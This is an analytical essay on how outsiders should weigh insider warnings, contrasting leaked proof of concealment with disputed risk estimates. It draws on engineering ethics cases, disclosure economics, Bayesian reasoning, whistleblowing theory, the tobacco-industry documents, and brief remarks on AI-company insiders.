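# Insider warnings: exposing what a company hid versus disputing how large a risk is

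## Two grounds for an insider's warning

People who work inside an organisation and tell outsiders about a harm or danger it creates are usually called whistleblowers. Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, described them as people who sound an alarm from within, "aiming to spotlight neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest". That description covers two different kinds of warning. An insider might reveal that the organisation knew about a danger and hid it, perhaps by producing a memo, or might argue that a risk is larger than the organisation says, such as one in a hundred rather than one in a million.

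In a *revealed concealment*, an insider shows that an organisation knew a fact that matters to the public and hid or denied it. In a *disputed risk judgment*, an insider holds that a danger is more likely or graver than the organisation says, or that its precautions are too weak, on a matter where informed people can disagree. Newspapers tend to call both insiders whistleblowers, but the public has to assess their warnings differently. Anyone can read a memo that reveals a concealment, but a risk judgment has to be argued over, usually by people who know the subject, and they may still be arguing when the danger arrives or fails to.

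### Three questions and an imaginary factory

A reader can sort most warnings by asking whether there is a fact that could be shown true or false today, whether the organisation knew it, and whether the organisation withheld or denied it.

In a hypothetical case, a chemical works has a large tank of chlorine half a mile from a town. The tank's relief valve, which should open before the pressure can burst the steel, fails its test. The manager reads the result but tells the town council that the valve passed. A technician takes the test sheet to a newspaper. This is revealed concealment backed by checkable evidence, meaning documents, records or test results that an outsider can verify without trusting the person who brings them. A reporter can compare the sheet with the council's minutes, and an inspector can test the valve again.

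Now suppose that the valve passed and that everybody has the same records. The managers put the chance of a large chlorine release at one in a million per year. One of their engineers thinks they are too optimistic about how old steel corrodes, and puts it at one in a hundred. Nobody hid anything, so she has no memo to show, and her warning would rest on a disputed risk judgment. Over thirty years, her figure means roughly a 26% chance of a release and theirs means 0.003%, so it matters a great deal who is right. Waiting would do very little to settle the question, because even if she is right, the chance of ten years in a row without a release is about 90%. An inspector could measure the thickness of the steel, which would help, but nobody can observe the probability of a release directly.

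Two mixed types lie between these. In a *hidden internal estimate*, people in the organisation judged a risk serious, and someone kept that judgment from the public or from those deciding. Suppose the works' safety team studies the tank and estimates a one-in-fifty chance of failure, but the director leaves the study out of the licence application and writes "one in a million" instead. An outsider can establish that the study exists and that the director read it. This doesn't settle whether the tank has a one-in-fifty chance of failing, since the safety team could be wrong. The study can also be concealed within the company, for example from the board of directors.

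A *broken undertaking* is a failure to keep a stated safety promise or procedure, which an outsider can check without agreeing on how large the risk is. The company promises the town that it will empty the tank every spring for an outside inspection, but one spring, with orders running late, it leaves the tank full. A resident who has no idea how likely chlorine tanks are to burst can still see that the company broke its promise. The promise need not be legally binding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that an AI developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy may clearly create a risk and still violate no existing law.

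| Type of warning | A fact that could be shown true or false today? | Did the organisation know it? | Did it withhold or deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed concealment | Yes: the valve failed its test | Yes | Yes |
| Disputed risk judgment | No: the dispute is about the odds of a release | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Hidden internal estimate | Yes, but only that the safety team arrived at one in fifty | Yes | Yes |
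| Broken undertaking | Yes: the tank stayed full in spring | Almost always | Sometimes |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. An organisation knows things only through the people in it, and a test sheet in a technician's drawer is much weaker evidence that the company knew than one on the director's desk. Much of the work in a concealment case is therefore showing who read what, and when. Withholding is also hard to define. Companies keep most of their affairs private, and silence about a fact starts to look like concealment when the public had good reason to expect to be told, or when somebody told them the opposite.

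One person can also make several claims at once, so it is safer to classify each claim than the person making it. The technician with the test sheet may add that the tank will blow within the year. The sheet proves the lie to the council, but it is only some evidence about the valve and very weak evidence that the tank will blow that soon.

### What the type does not settle

The type describes the ground of a warning, and a warning of either type can concern a small danger or a large one. If the failed valve had a working backup, the manager told a disgraceful lie about a small risk, while the honest disagreement about corrosion could concern the lives of everyone in the town. The type also doesn't show whether the insider is honest. A scrupulous dissenter can be wrong, and a leaker can release a genuine document but leave out the follow-up that explains it.

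Standard accounts of whistleblowing nevertheless fit concealment better. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a textbook resource, reserves the word for members of an organisation with good grounds to think it is doing something seriously immoral or illegal, who report this through an unauthorised channel in order to stop it. The engineer with the one-in-a-hundred figure may think her colleagues have made a mistake, not that they have done wrong. *When Should You Blow the Whistle*, from Ethics Sage, summarises the business ethicist Richard De George's five conditions for justified whistleblowing. The harm must be serious, the employee must first go to a supervisor and then if necessary up to the board, going public must have a reasonable prospect of protecting people, and the employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer. The technician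 easily meets the evidence condition, but the engineer will struggle to, since her dispute is by definition one on which reasonable and informed people disagree.

Famous cases also mostly involve wrongdoing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable ones. At least 90% of them knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and the most common kinds were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%). This is weak evidence of how often insiders dissent over a risk, because the lists contain well-known people whose warnings had some effect. An engineer who thought a risk was larger than her employer said but was ignored is unlikely to be on them. Still, if people think of these cases when they hear "whistleblower", they expect an insider to report wrongdoing.

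### Knowledge and "personal opinion" in engineering ethics

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how the NSPE code of ethics applies to particular situations. Its opinion in Case 08-10, *Public Welfare*, which concerns the design of medical equipment, depends partly on the difference between knowing a fact and judging a risk.

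An engineer works for a company the board calls MedTech. A colleague asks him to look over a respirator for infants. He is not an expert on respirators, but he concludes that a relief valve may be in the wrong place, which in some circumstances could expose a baby's lungs to dangerously high pressure. Nobody has reported an incident. Fixing the problem would stop production for part of a week. He tells a manager, who is not an engineer, and a month later he learns that nothing has changed and that hundreds of new respirators are on the market. When he presses again, the manager answers that a design team is still looking into it. The engineer says that if the company does not act promptly, he will have to report the matter to a federal regulator.

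The board compared him with an engineer in an older NSPE opinion, Case 76-4, *Public Welfare*, on information damaging to a client's interest. In that case, a state pollution authority gave a corporation 60 days to apply for a permit to discharge waste into a body of water. The corporation hired an engineer named Doe to show that the water would still meet the minimum standard. Doe found that it would not, and that fixing this would be very costly. He told the client, who paid him in full, ended the contract and instructed him not to write a report. Doe then learned that the corporation had presented data at a public hearing to support its view that the discharge met the standard. The board decided that he had an ethical obligation to report his findings to the authority.

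The board later described Doe as having information "within his personal knowledge", whereas the MedTech engineer faced a situation where "in his personal opinion, a serious risk may exist". The board concluded that it was unethical for the engineer to threaten to go to the regulator. It said he should first have found out what the company was already doing, then tried other routes inside it, and considered going outside only if those failed.

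The board based that conclusion on more than the contrast between knowledge and opinion. It also weighed the engineer's lack of expertise in the area, his having had no part in the design decisions, the likelihood that he was missing information, and the investigation that MedTech appeared to be running. The board might have reached a different conclusion about a respirator specialist with the same worry.

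Doe's "knowledge" is also less certain than it first appears. He had predicted what a discharge would do to a body of water, and in the board's original opinion he reported that the standards would "in his opinion" be violated. The legal minimum made his prediction firmer because the board presumed that falling below it was bad for public health, so Doe never had to argue about how many people the waste would harm, or how badly. By the three questions, his case is close to revealed concealment, though it also partly resembles a hidden internal estimate. NSPE warns in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that opinions from before 1980 are included for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, although the board has continued to cite this one.

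For the respirator case, the board seems to have drawn on *Infants Under Pressure* (Unger, 1999), which tells nearly the same story in fictionalised form and uses the same company name. The board's version is less certain about the defect, saying that the valve "may have been" incorrectly placed, where Unger's says that it "was incorrectly placed". The details match the experience of a real engineer, Salvador Castro, whose employer, Air-Shields, fired him in 1996 after he said he would go to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Salvador Castro*, Unger recounts asking an engineer with experience in the field to check the allegations, which the engineer found "clearly valid". According to *The Whistle-Blower's Dilemma* (Kumagai, 2004), the FDA forced a recall in December 1999, four years after Castro had pointed out the defect.

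So the warning that the board classed as personal opinion closely resembles one that turned out to be correct. Once somebody competent looked, it was hardly a matter of opinion, because an outside engineer can check the position of a valve and the pressure it lets through to a baby. Some other apparent disputes of judgment are probably also about checkable facts that nobody has yet checked.

A later NSPE opinion is closer to a pure disagreement about risk. A new consumer product has passed its company's standard safety tests, but an engineer there notices inconsistent performance and thinks it raises unusual safety concerns. The engineer asks for more tests, the company refuses because of cost and delay, and the engineer resigns. A year later a government agency calls a hearing on safety standards for such products, and the engineer wonders whether to testify. The board found the company's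 refusal "not unreasonable", since no standard for the product existed. It also found no clear ethical bar to testifying, provided that the engineer was competent in the subject, spoke objectively and truthfully, and kept to any confidentiality agreement. Nobody in this case behaved badly, which is rarely true when a company has concealed something. The confidentiality condition could weaken a dissenter's testimony, however, because the best evidence may be the company's own test data.

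The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civilian reactors, makes a similar division in its procedures for its own staff. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), an employee who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues who know the subject reviews it, and the agency aims to decide within 135 business days. Complaints of fraud, waste, abuse or misconduct go to the Inspector General, whose office investigates them under a separate procedure described in NRC's *Reporting Suspected Wrongdoing and Processing OIG Referrals* (2022). Employees who file a differing opinion can still take a safety concern to the Inspector General or to Congress. The division makes practical sense because an investigator can find out who signed a false statement but is poorly placed to judge whether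 an estimate of a reactor's accident odds is off by a factor of ten.

### The insiders and the open questions

Three groups of insiders matter most here. The tobacco insiders worked for or with American cigarette companies and, mainly in the 1990s, revealed what those companies privately knew about nicotine and disease. The nuclear engineers had helped to design or regulate reactors and, from the 1970s on, said publicly that serious accidents were more likely, or safeguards weaker, than their employers maintained. The AI insiders come from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them warn of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or damage on a similar scale. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the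 companies were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

The tobacco insiders may have won because they had documents, while others have had a harder time because they had only their judgment. That explanation involves several separate questions. How much more should a careful outsider believe in a danger after seeing proof that a company hid something about it? Do ordinary people understand and believe such a warning more readily? If they do, is it because of the documents, anger at having been lied to, or the large number of smokers already dying when the papers came out? Disputed judgments have sometimes prevailed too, and it matters whether they did so before the accident or only after it. For AI, another factual question is how many recent warnings rest on a judgment of risk alone and how many come with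 something an outsider could check.

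## What an outsider can reasonably infer from each kind of warning

An outsider should usually learn more from one authenticated document than from one alarmed employee, even an honest and expert one, because checking the employee's judgment means redoing much of the work behind it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen and buyers rather than insiders and the public.

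### Claims that a listener can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, started from the difference between claims that a third party can easily verify and claims that nobody can. Anyone with a scale can check what a jeweller says a diamond weighs. But if a doctor says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a patient can't verify it, mainly because it isn't clear what "best" means.

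When claims are easy to verify, silence is informative too. Grossman's example is a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can say nothing or be vague, as in "at least six". A sensible buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer will take silence to mean the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller may as well state the true number.

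In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom pointed out that this depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. He also showed that if the buyer only has time for a few pieces of data, the salesman can pick the most favourable ones.

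An insider can help outsiders even without leaking a document, by telling them what to ask for. Suppose she tells the town council that the chlorine works tested its relief valve in March. If the council asks for the result and the manager refuses to show it, the council has good reason to suspect a failure. It couldn't have inferred anything from his silence without knowing about the test. Leakers, like companies, choose what to reveal. Someone who hands over three memos out of thousands has probably picked the three worst, so a reader should expect the rest to be milder.

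The corrosion engineer, who puts the risk at one in a hundred when the managers put it at one in a million, is closer to the ulcer doctor. Economists call unverifiable statements like hers "cheap talk". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where people can lie without direct penalty, as the opposite extreme from verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but not lie. Most real warnings fall in between, because an engineer who makes up a figure risks her reputation.

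A warning can be informative even if the listener can't check it and the speaker faces no penalty for exaggerating. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly convey a rough category, though not an exact value. In a simple case of the model, danger runs from 0 to 10, every level is equally likely as far as the town knows, and the town wants precautions that match the danger. The engineer is more cautious and always wants precautions one point higher. If the town believed her exact figures, she would do best to add a point to each, so the town can't take them at face value.

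The town can believe her, however, if she only ever says "low" for a danger under 3 and "high" for anything above it. The town answers "low" with precautions of 1.5 and "high" with 6.5, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 3 she wants 4, which is equally far from both. She is better off saying "low" below 3 and "high" above it, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted precautions 2.5 points higher than the town did, the town could learn nothing from her words. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, and reveals nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

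Townspeople who consider a dissenting insider a bit of a worrier can still learn something from her warning that the risk is high, but they shouldn't put much weight on whether she says one in a hundred or one in eighty.

### What a resignation adds

Resigning over a warning is better evidence of sincerity than only stating it. *Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007) cites research by Rothschild and Miethe on whistleblowers in general, in which two thirds lost their jobs or had to retire and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. Somebody who doesn't believe her own warning has little reason to accept those consequences. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least 87% appeared to act at least partly from moral motives, although they say that such a surprising result should invite scepticism.

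Giving up something valuable to resign is therefore decent evidence of sincerity. Its strength depends on how much the person gave up, which may be very little if she had a better offer elsewhere.

An engineer who resigns over her reading of corrosion data loses just as much if she has misread the data as if she has read it correctly, so her resignation is not evidence that she is right. Grossman's analysis of warranties describes a more informative kind of cost. Buyers can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. Bad cars break down more often, so a guarantee against breakdown costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one.

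The managers of the chlorine works could offer something similar by promising the town full compensation for any release. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage, the promise would cost an expected $1,000 a year at their odds and $10 million a year at the engineer's. If they hesitated, the town would learn something about what they really believe. This doesn't work for a disaster so large that the company could never pay.

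An insider's motives matter much less when the warning comes with a document. Bouville thinks he should obviously still thank someone who saved his life out of revenge or greed. Similarly, a genuine test sheet is no less genuine because the technician who leaked it wanted to get back at his boss. But when an insider offers only her judgment, an outsider has to ask about her motives, her competence and what data she has seen.

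### One document against a thousand employees

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each kind of evidence should change their confidence in a claim. They multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's product is gravely dangerous and a 90% chance that the danger is mild, so the odds are 1 to 9. Then an authenticated document comes out. Such a document would surface half the time if the danger were grave and one time in 200 if it were mild, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. Multiplying the original odds by 100 gives new odds of 100 to 9, which is about a 92% chance (100 / 109) that the product is gravely dangerous.

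It matters that the document is authenticated. Suppose there were a 5% chance that somebody would forge a document like this one, whether the danger were grave or mild. The outsider would expect to see one about 52.5% of the time if it were grave and 5.5% if it were mild. The likelihood ratio would fall to just under 10, and her belief that the danger is grave would rise only to about 52%.

Now suppose there is no document, but the outsider learns that at least one employee has resigned in alarm. The company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so if the danger is grave and a 0.5% chance if it is mild. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, if the danger is grave, and 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%, if it is mild. The likelihood ratio is about 1.007, so the outsider's belief that the danger is grave rises only from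 10% to 10.06%. Milgrom calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, and this news is very nearly neutral.

The total number of resignations is much more useful. If exactly k people resign, the likelihood ratio is

(0.01 / 0.005)^k × (0.99 / 0.995)^(1000 − k)

Each person who resigns doubles the odds that the danger is grave, and each person who stays lowers them by about half a percent. With ten resignations, the people who quit multiply the odds by 1,024 and the 990 who stayed multiply them by 0.0068, for a combined factor of about 7. The odds become 7 to 9, a probability of 44%. With five resignations, the combined factor is 32 × 0.0067, or about 0.21, and the outsider's belief drops to 2%. It drops even though five people have quit in alarm, because five is the number she should expect if the danger is mild.

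| What the outsider learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the danger is grave, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An authenticated document | 100 | 92% |
| At least one person resigned | 1.007 | 10.06% |
| Exactly 5 resigned | 0.21 | 2% |
| Exactly 7 resigned | 0.86 | 9% |
| Exactly 8 resigned | 1.7 | 16% |
| Exactly 10 resigned | 7.0 | 44% |
| Exactly 14 resigned | 114 | 93% |

With these numbers, it takes 14 resignations to provide as much evidence as the document. I wouldn't apply that figure to any real company, but the general pattern doesn't depend on it.

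Some leaked documents are closer in evidential weight to a resignation than to a test result. In a company of 1,000 employees, someone has probably written a worried email whether or not the danger is grave, so a leaked email of this kind has a likelihood ratio nearer to 1 than to 100. A failed test, or a study that the board commissioned and then hid, deserves far more weight.

### Followers and unknown rates

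The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which they often don't. Suppose the 1,000 employees work in 100 teams of ten, and each team leaves or stays together, with the same 1% and 0.5% chances as before. Ten resignations then reflect a single team's decision. The likelihood ratio is 2 × (0.99 / 0.995)^99, or about 1.2, and the outsider's belief rises from 10% to 12%, not to 44%.

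Influence can suppress warnings too. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this for Britain's National Health Service. In the model, the investigator upholds a report of a severe violation that outsiders can verify, whatever the whistleblower's colleagues do. In less clear cases, the investigator considers how many colleagues support the report. But colleagues are better off withholding support if they expect the investigator to reject the report, so a genuine report could fail because everyone expected it to.

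Fear has a similar effect. Beri and Baker looked for possible deterrents among the 30 whistleblowers they studied. They found retaliation in 13 cases, social pressures in 14, and a lack of trust that anyone would act in 12, though many other cases were unclear. All 30 people spoke up anyway, but it is reasonable to guess that many others facing the same pressures did not.

The outsider could correct for fear if she knew how much it lowered the resignation rate, but she usually doesn't. Perhaps the company pays so well that only 0.5% of employees would resign over a grave danger and 0.25% over a mild one. Ten resignations should then raise her belief that the danger is grave from 10% to about 90%. Or perhaps the company tends to hire anxious people, and the rates are 2% and 1%, in which case ten resignations should lower her belief to about 0.5%. If she considers these two possibilities and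 the original rates equally likely, the effects nearly cancel, and her belief stays at about 10%.

To infer more from departures at a company, an outsider would need to know how many people usually leave, how many of those who stayed are also worried, and whether those who left had talked each other into leaving. She would learn more from an anonymous survey of the whole staff than from a list of departures. The same applies to headline counts of researchers leaving AI companies.

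### The most alarmed person in the building

With a lone dissenter, outsiders also hear from whoever was alarmed enough to speak, rather than from a random employee. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analysed this problem for any action that each member of a group can take alone. In its model, everyone wants to serve the common good but estimates the action's value with some random error. If each person has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm equals the typical error, four people are enough to bring that chance to about 50%.

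The highest estimate in a group tends to get further above the truth as more people join, even if everyone is honest and unbiased. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group's average judgment gets closer to the truth as the group grows, provided that its members are right more often than not and make independent errors.

The effect can be very large for estimates of small risks. Suppose 1,000 engineers estimate the chance of an accident, and the true chance is one in a million. Their estimates are right on average, measured in powers of ten, but are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. We would expect the most alarmed engineer to estimate about one in 600. If she goes to the newspapers, readers will see a sincere estimate that is more than a thousand times too high.

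This should make a dissenter more reluctant to act on her own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she imagine she is the most extreme person in the group and ask what the action would then be worth. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever acting looks better than doing nothing, but each of four people should act only if it looks better by at least one standard deviation. They also suggest deferring to a majority vote, or to her best guess of how the group would vote.

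Bostrom and colleagues consider an objection to their principle that people should defer to how most others with the same information would vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with his clearance would presumably have voted against the leak, so on this principle he apparently should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. I find the last reply the most relevant here, because if fear of retaliation keeps most worried employees silent, telling them to be more deferential could easily make things worse.

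The same selection effect applies to employers. If several companies could each launch a hazardous product, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to launch first. An outsider who discounts the dissenter's risk estimate because it is the highest should also discount that company's estimate because it is the lowest.

Ellsberg's views on leaking may have been very unusual among people with his clearance, but this has no bearing on what the papers contained. One witness is enough to establish that a document exists, but to estimate a risk, an outsider needs to know what the typical engineer thinks, how much engineers disagree, and whether those who have studied the data are more worried than those who haven't. Even that could mislead her if all of them learned to estimate corrosion from the same faulty handbook.

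### When an insider may speak, and when she must

What an outsider should believe is separate from what an insider should do. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces Richard De George's five conditions, which fall into two groups. Under one group, it is permissible for an engineer to go public if the harm is serious and she has already tried her superiors and the board.

The permission becomes an obligation only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. *The De George Criteria*, a teaching page based on De George's 1990 version, requires only a reasonable chance that going public will succeed.

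If the corrosion engineer has already been to the board, De George's scheme seems to permit her to warn the town on her judgment alone, without a memo, but it doesn't oblige her to. The condition about harm is harder to apply. In Lee's wording it concerns harm that the product "will" do, while the engineer is claiming a one-in-a-hundred chance per year. The 1990 version's "substantial threat" suits her better, but somebody still has to decide whether the threat is substantial. If her own belief is enough, anyone who sincerely believes there is a substantial threat qualifies. If the threat has to be real, she can't know whether she had permission until the dispute about the steel is settled. The sensible reading is probably that she needs good grounds and some competence in the subject, which is roughly what the NSPE board wanted from the respirator engineer.

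Whether the condition about evidence is met also depends on the impartial observer's starting probability. The document with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a starting probability of 10% to 92%, but raises one of 1% only to about 50%.

Bouville complains that De George draws the line between permissible and obligatory whistleblowing without considering the harm to the employee. The philosopher Michael Davis objected to the whole approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), arguing that the standard theory doesn't fit actual whistleblowers. It describes them as people who prevent harm without suffering too much themselves, but they often suffer terribly. Many expose wrongs, such as fraud, that threaten no serious physical harm, and they often fail to prevent anything. Davis's test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the commission investigating the loss of the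 space shuttle *Challenger*, when it was too late to prevent the accident.

Davis proposed that the duty comes from complicity instead. In a passage that Oxford University Press quotes, he writes that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On his theory, a voluntary member of an organisation must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true. The duty holds even if she has no documents that would persuade a stranger and no prospect of success. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the standard theory and the famous cases.

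Complicity theory seems more helpful to a dissenter without documents, but it requires wrongdoing, and an honest mistake about steel isn't obviously wrongdoing. The engineer could answer that imposing a 1% yearly chance of disaster on a town is seriously wrong whatever the managers sincerely believe, particularly if they refused to measure the steel. Her duty to the town would then depend on the disputed risk. She may well have a duty to speak if she is right about it, but if the true figure is one in a million, her belief was false and she never had that duty.

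Oxford University Press also mentions a view on which whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. This view makes the engineer's warning easier to justify, because it doesn't require proof or wrongdoing. People who live half a mile from a chlorine tank might reasonably want to know that a competent engineer disagrees with the official figure, so they can decide for themselves whether to move or demand an inspection. However, a badly mistaken warning could lead them to make worse decisions than they would have made without it.

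### Why listen without proof

Insiders often know things that they can't easily show. ASME's *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action* makes this point about engineers, whose technical knowledge and position in an organisation let them detect problems that affect the public. Grossman's doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his real contribution to the study of ulcers. That information would help a patient choose between two doctors, but it would take too long to communicate. An engineer who has spent ten years looking at corroded tanks may be in the same position, so her failure to convince the council in an afternoon isn't a sign that she is wrong.

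Proof that the engineer is right might also not come until the accident happens. Until then, the managers could cite every year without an accident as evidence that she was too pessimistic, although any given year would probably pass without one even if her estimate were correct.

A town can also reasonably act on a warning it thinks is probably wrong. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion accident that year. If the residents think there is a 10% chance that the engineer's figure is right, and otherwise accept the managers' figure, the overall chance of an accident is about one in a thousand. The expected loss is then about $1 million, which is what the inspection costs. If they give the engineer a 20% chance of being right, the expected loss is about $2 million, and the inspection is clearly worth the money.

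This argument has a limit, because almost every large company will have somebody who is alarmed, and a public that acted on every warning would have to stop everything. It also supports some precautions much better than others. On these figures, closing the works for a year wouldn't be worth it even if the engineer were right, because it would cost $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. Measuring the steel or surveying the other engineers anonymously would cost far less and could show whether a closure is needed. If the company won't allow even that, the town has good reason to suspect the worst, like Grossman's buyer with an unlabelled box of apples.

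## What tobacco insiders revealed

The main danger of cigarettes was already widely known when the most famous tobacco insiders came forward in the mid-1990s. Britain's Royal College of Physicians reported in March 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer and bronchitis, according to a timeline from Investigating Power. The US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public-health doctor, reached the same conclusion about lung cancer in 1964, and a later Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988. By then more than 40 million Americans had quit smoking.

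If a newspaper reader was already 95% sure that smoking causes lung cancer, a leaked memo could raise that confidence by at most five percentage points. But it could still greatly change the reader's view of the manufacturers, by showing that they had known too and had denied it.

The gap between public and private knowledge varied by subject. The table draws mainly on a federal fraud case against the industry, as the D.C. Circuit appeals court described it in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

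| Subject | What health authorities had told the public | What the companies knew | What the companies said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | A cause, in 1962 and 1964 | Increasingly clear to them from the 1950s on | Not proven |
| Addiction | A habit in 1964, an addiction in 1988 | Brown & Williamson's top lawyer called nicotine addictive in 1963 | Not addictive, as late as 1994 |
| "Light" cigarettes | For some years, less than the companies knew | By the early 1970s, that light brands were unlikely to be healthier, because smokers puffed harder | Marketed as the healthier choice |
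| Secondhand smoke | A hazard, in 1986 | Their own research pointed to hazards from the 1970s | Not shown to be a hazard |

Someone who followed the news in 1964 knew almost as much about smoking and lung cancer as the companies' own scientists, but at least one company lawyer recognized that nicotine was addictive 25 years before the Surgeon General did.

### Seven executives under oath

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* reproduces part of the hearing, in which William Campbell of Philip Morris said that smoking is not addictive and compared cigarettes to coffee. When another congressman asked the other executives about nicotine, most gave some version of "I believe that nicotine is not addictive", as quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under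 Oath*. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard also said the data did not convince him that smoking causes death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

These answers are harder to refute than they look. "I believe" is a claim about the speaker's state of mind, and James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds was arguing about a definition when he said that cigarettes don't meet the classic test for addiction because they cause no intoxication. An outsider could use medical journals to show that the executives disagreed with nearly every expert, but not that they disagreed with their own staff.

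### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette company. He took thousands of pages of the company's confidential files. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, two lawyers suing the industry on behalf of Mississippi passed the papers to Congress, and an anonymous source calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent them to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco.

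Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel, wrote the most famous of these papers in July 1963 to plan for the Surgeon General's coming report. He stated that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. Thomas Sandefur, who ran the company in 1994, swore he believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo is good evidence of what the company once knew, but weaker evidence that Sandefur lied, since he might never have read it.

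Yeaman was more guarded about cancer than people often suppose. In the passage that Frontline's commentary treats as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, he was listing charges he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would make, and he added that the industry disputed them. Elsewhere he wrote that the odds were heavily against proving smoke harmless, and that researchers would probably find some mix of its constituents conducive to cancer. This part of the memo is a lawyer's hidden internal estimate. Yeaman also wanted the industry to pay for serious cancer research, share any really good filter with competitors and print a voluntary warning on the pack.

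An outsider could read the documents and compare their dates and authors with the company's public statements at the time. Glantz's team did this in a series of articles in a leading medical journal. One of them, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), covers 22 years of company research and comment on nicotine. It also draws on the private papers of a former officer of Brown & Williamson's parent company, which gave readers a source other than Williams.

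In February 1996, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* described the documents to a national audience. Lautenberg (1996) put the full transcript into the Congressional Record under the title *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*. Gordon Smith, a lawyer speaking for Brown & Williamson, told the programme that it was absurd to compare tobacco's addictiveness with cocaine's and that 50 million people chose to smoke, but neither point bears on whether Yeaman wrote the memo.

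### The rats at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in 1980 to build a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, where he worked with Paul Mele. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would keep its rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart.

*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* describes how DeNoble and Mele measured whether rats wanted nicotine. A rat sat in a chamber with two levers, one of which did nothing while the other pumped nicotine into its vein. If the rat kept pressing the second lever, nicotine was a "reinforcer". Earlier researchers had used food to encourage the pressing, which made it hard to tell what the rat wanted. DeNoble and Mele managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the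 brain did not press for nicotine, while rats given a drug that blocks its effects only elsewhere in the body kept pressing.

Philip Morris approved the paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. In July, two months before publication, managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. In April 1984 they closed the laboratory and told him to kill the animals. According to DeNoble, they said the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. In 1985 he asked again for permission to publish, and the company refused. He and Mele submitted the paper anyway in 1986, but withdrew it again after a company lawyer wrote that any further breach of their confidentiality agreements would "result in action being taken".

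Waxman released the paper on 31 March 1994, two weeks before the executives testified. Outsiders could then read it and ask the journal about it. The journal's former editor, Herbert Barry, confirmed the paper's forced withdrawal, according to the Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*.

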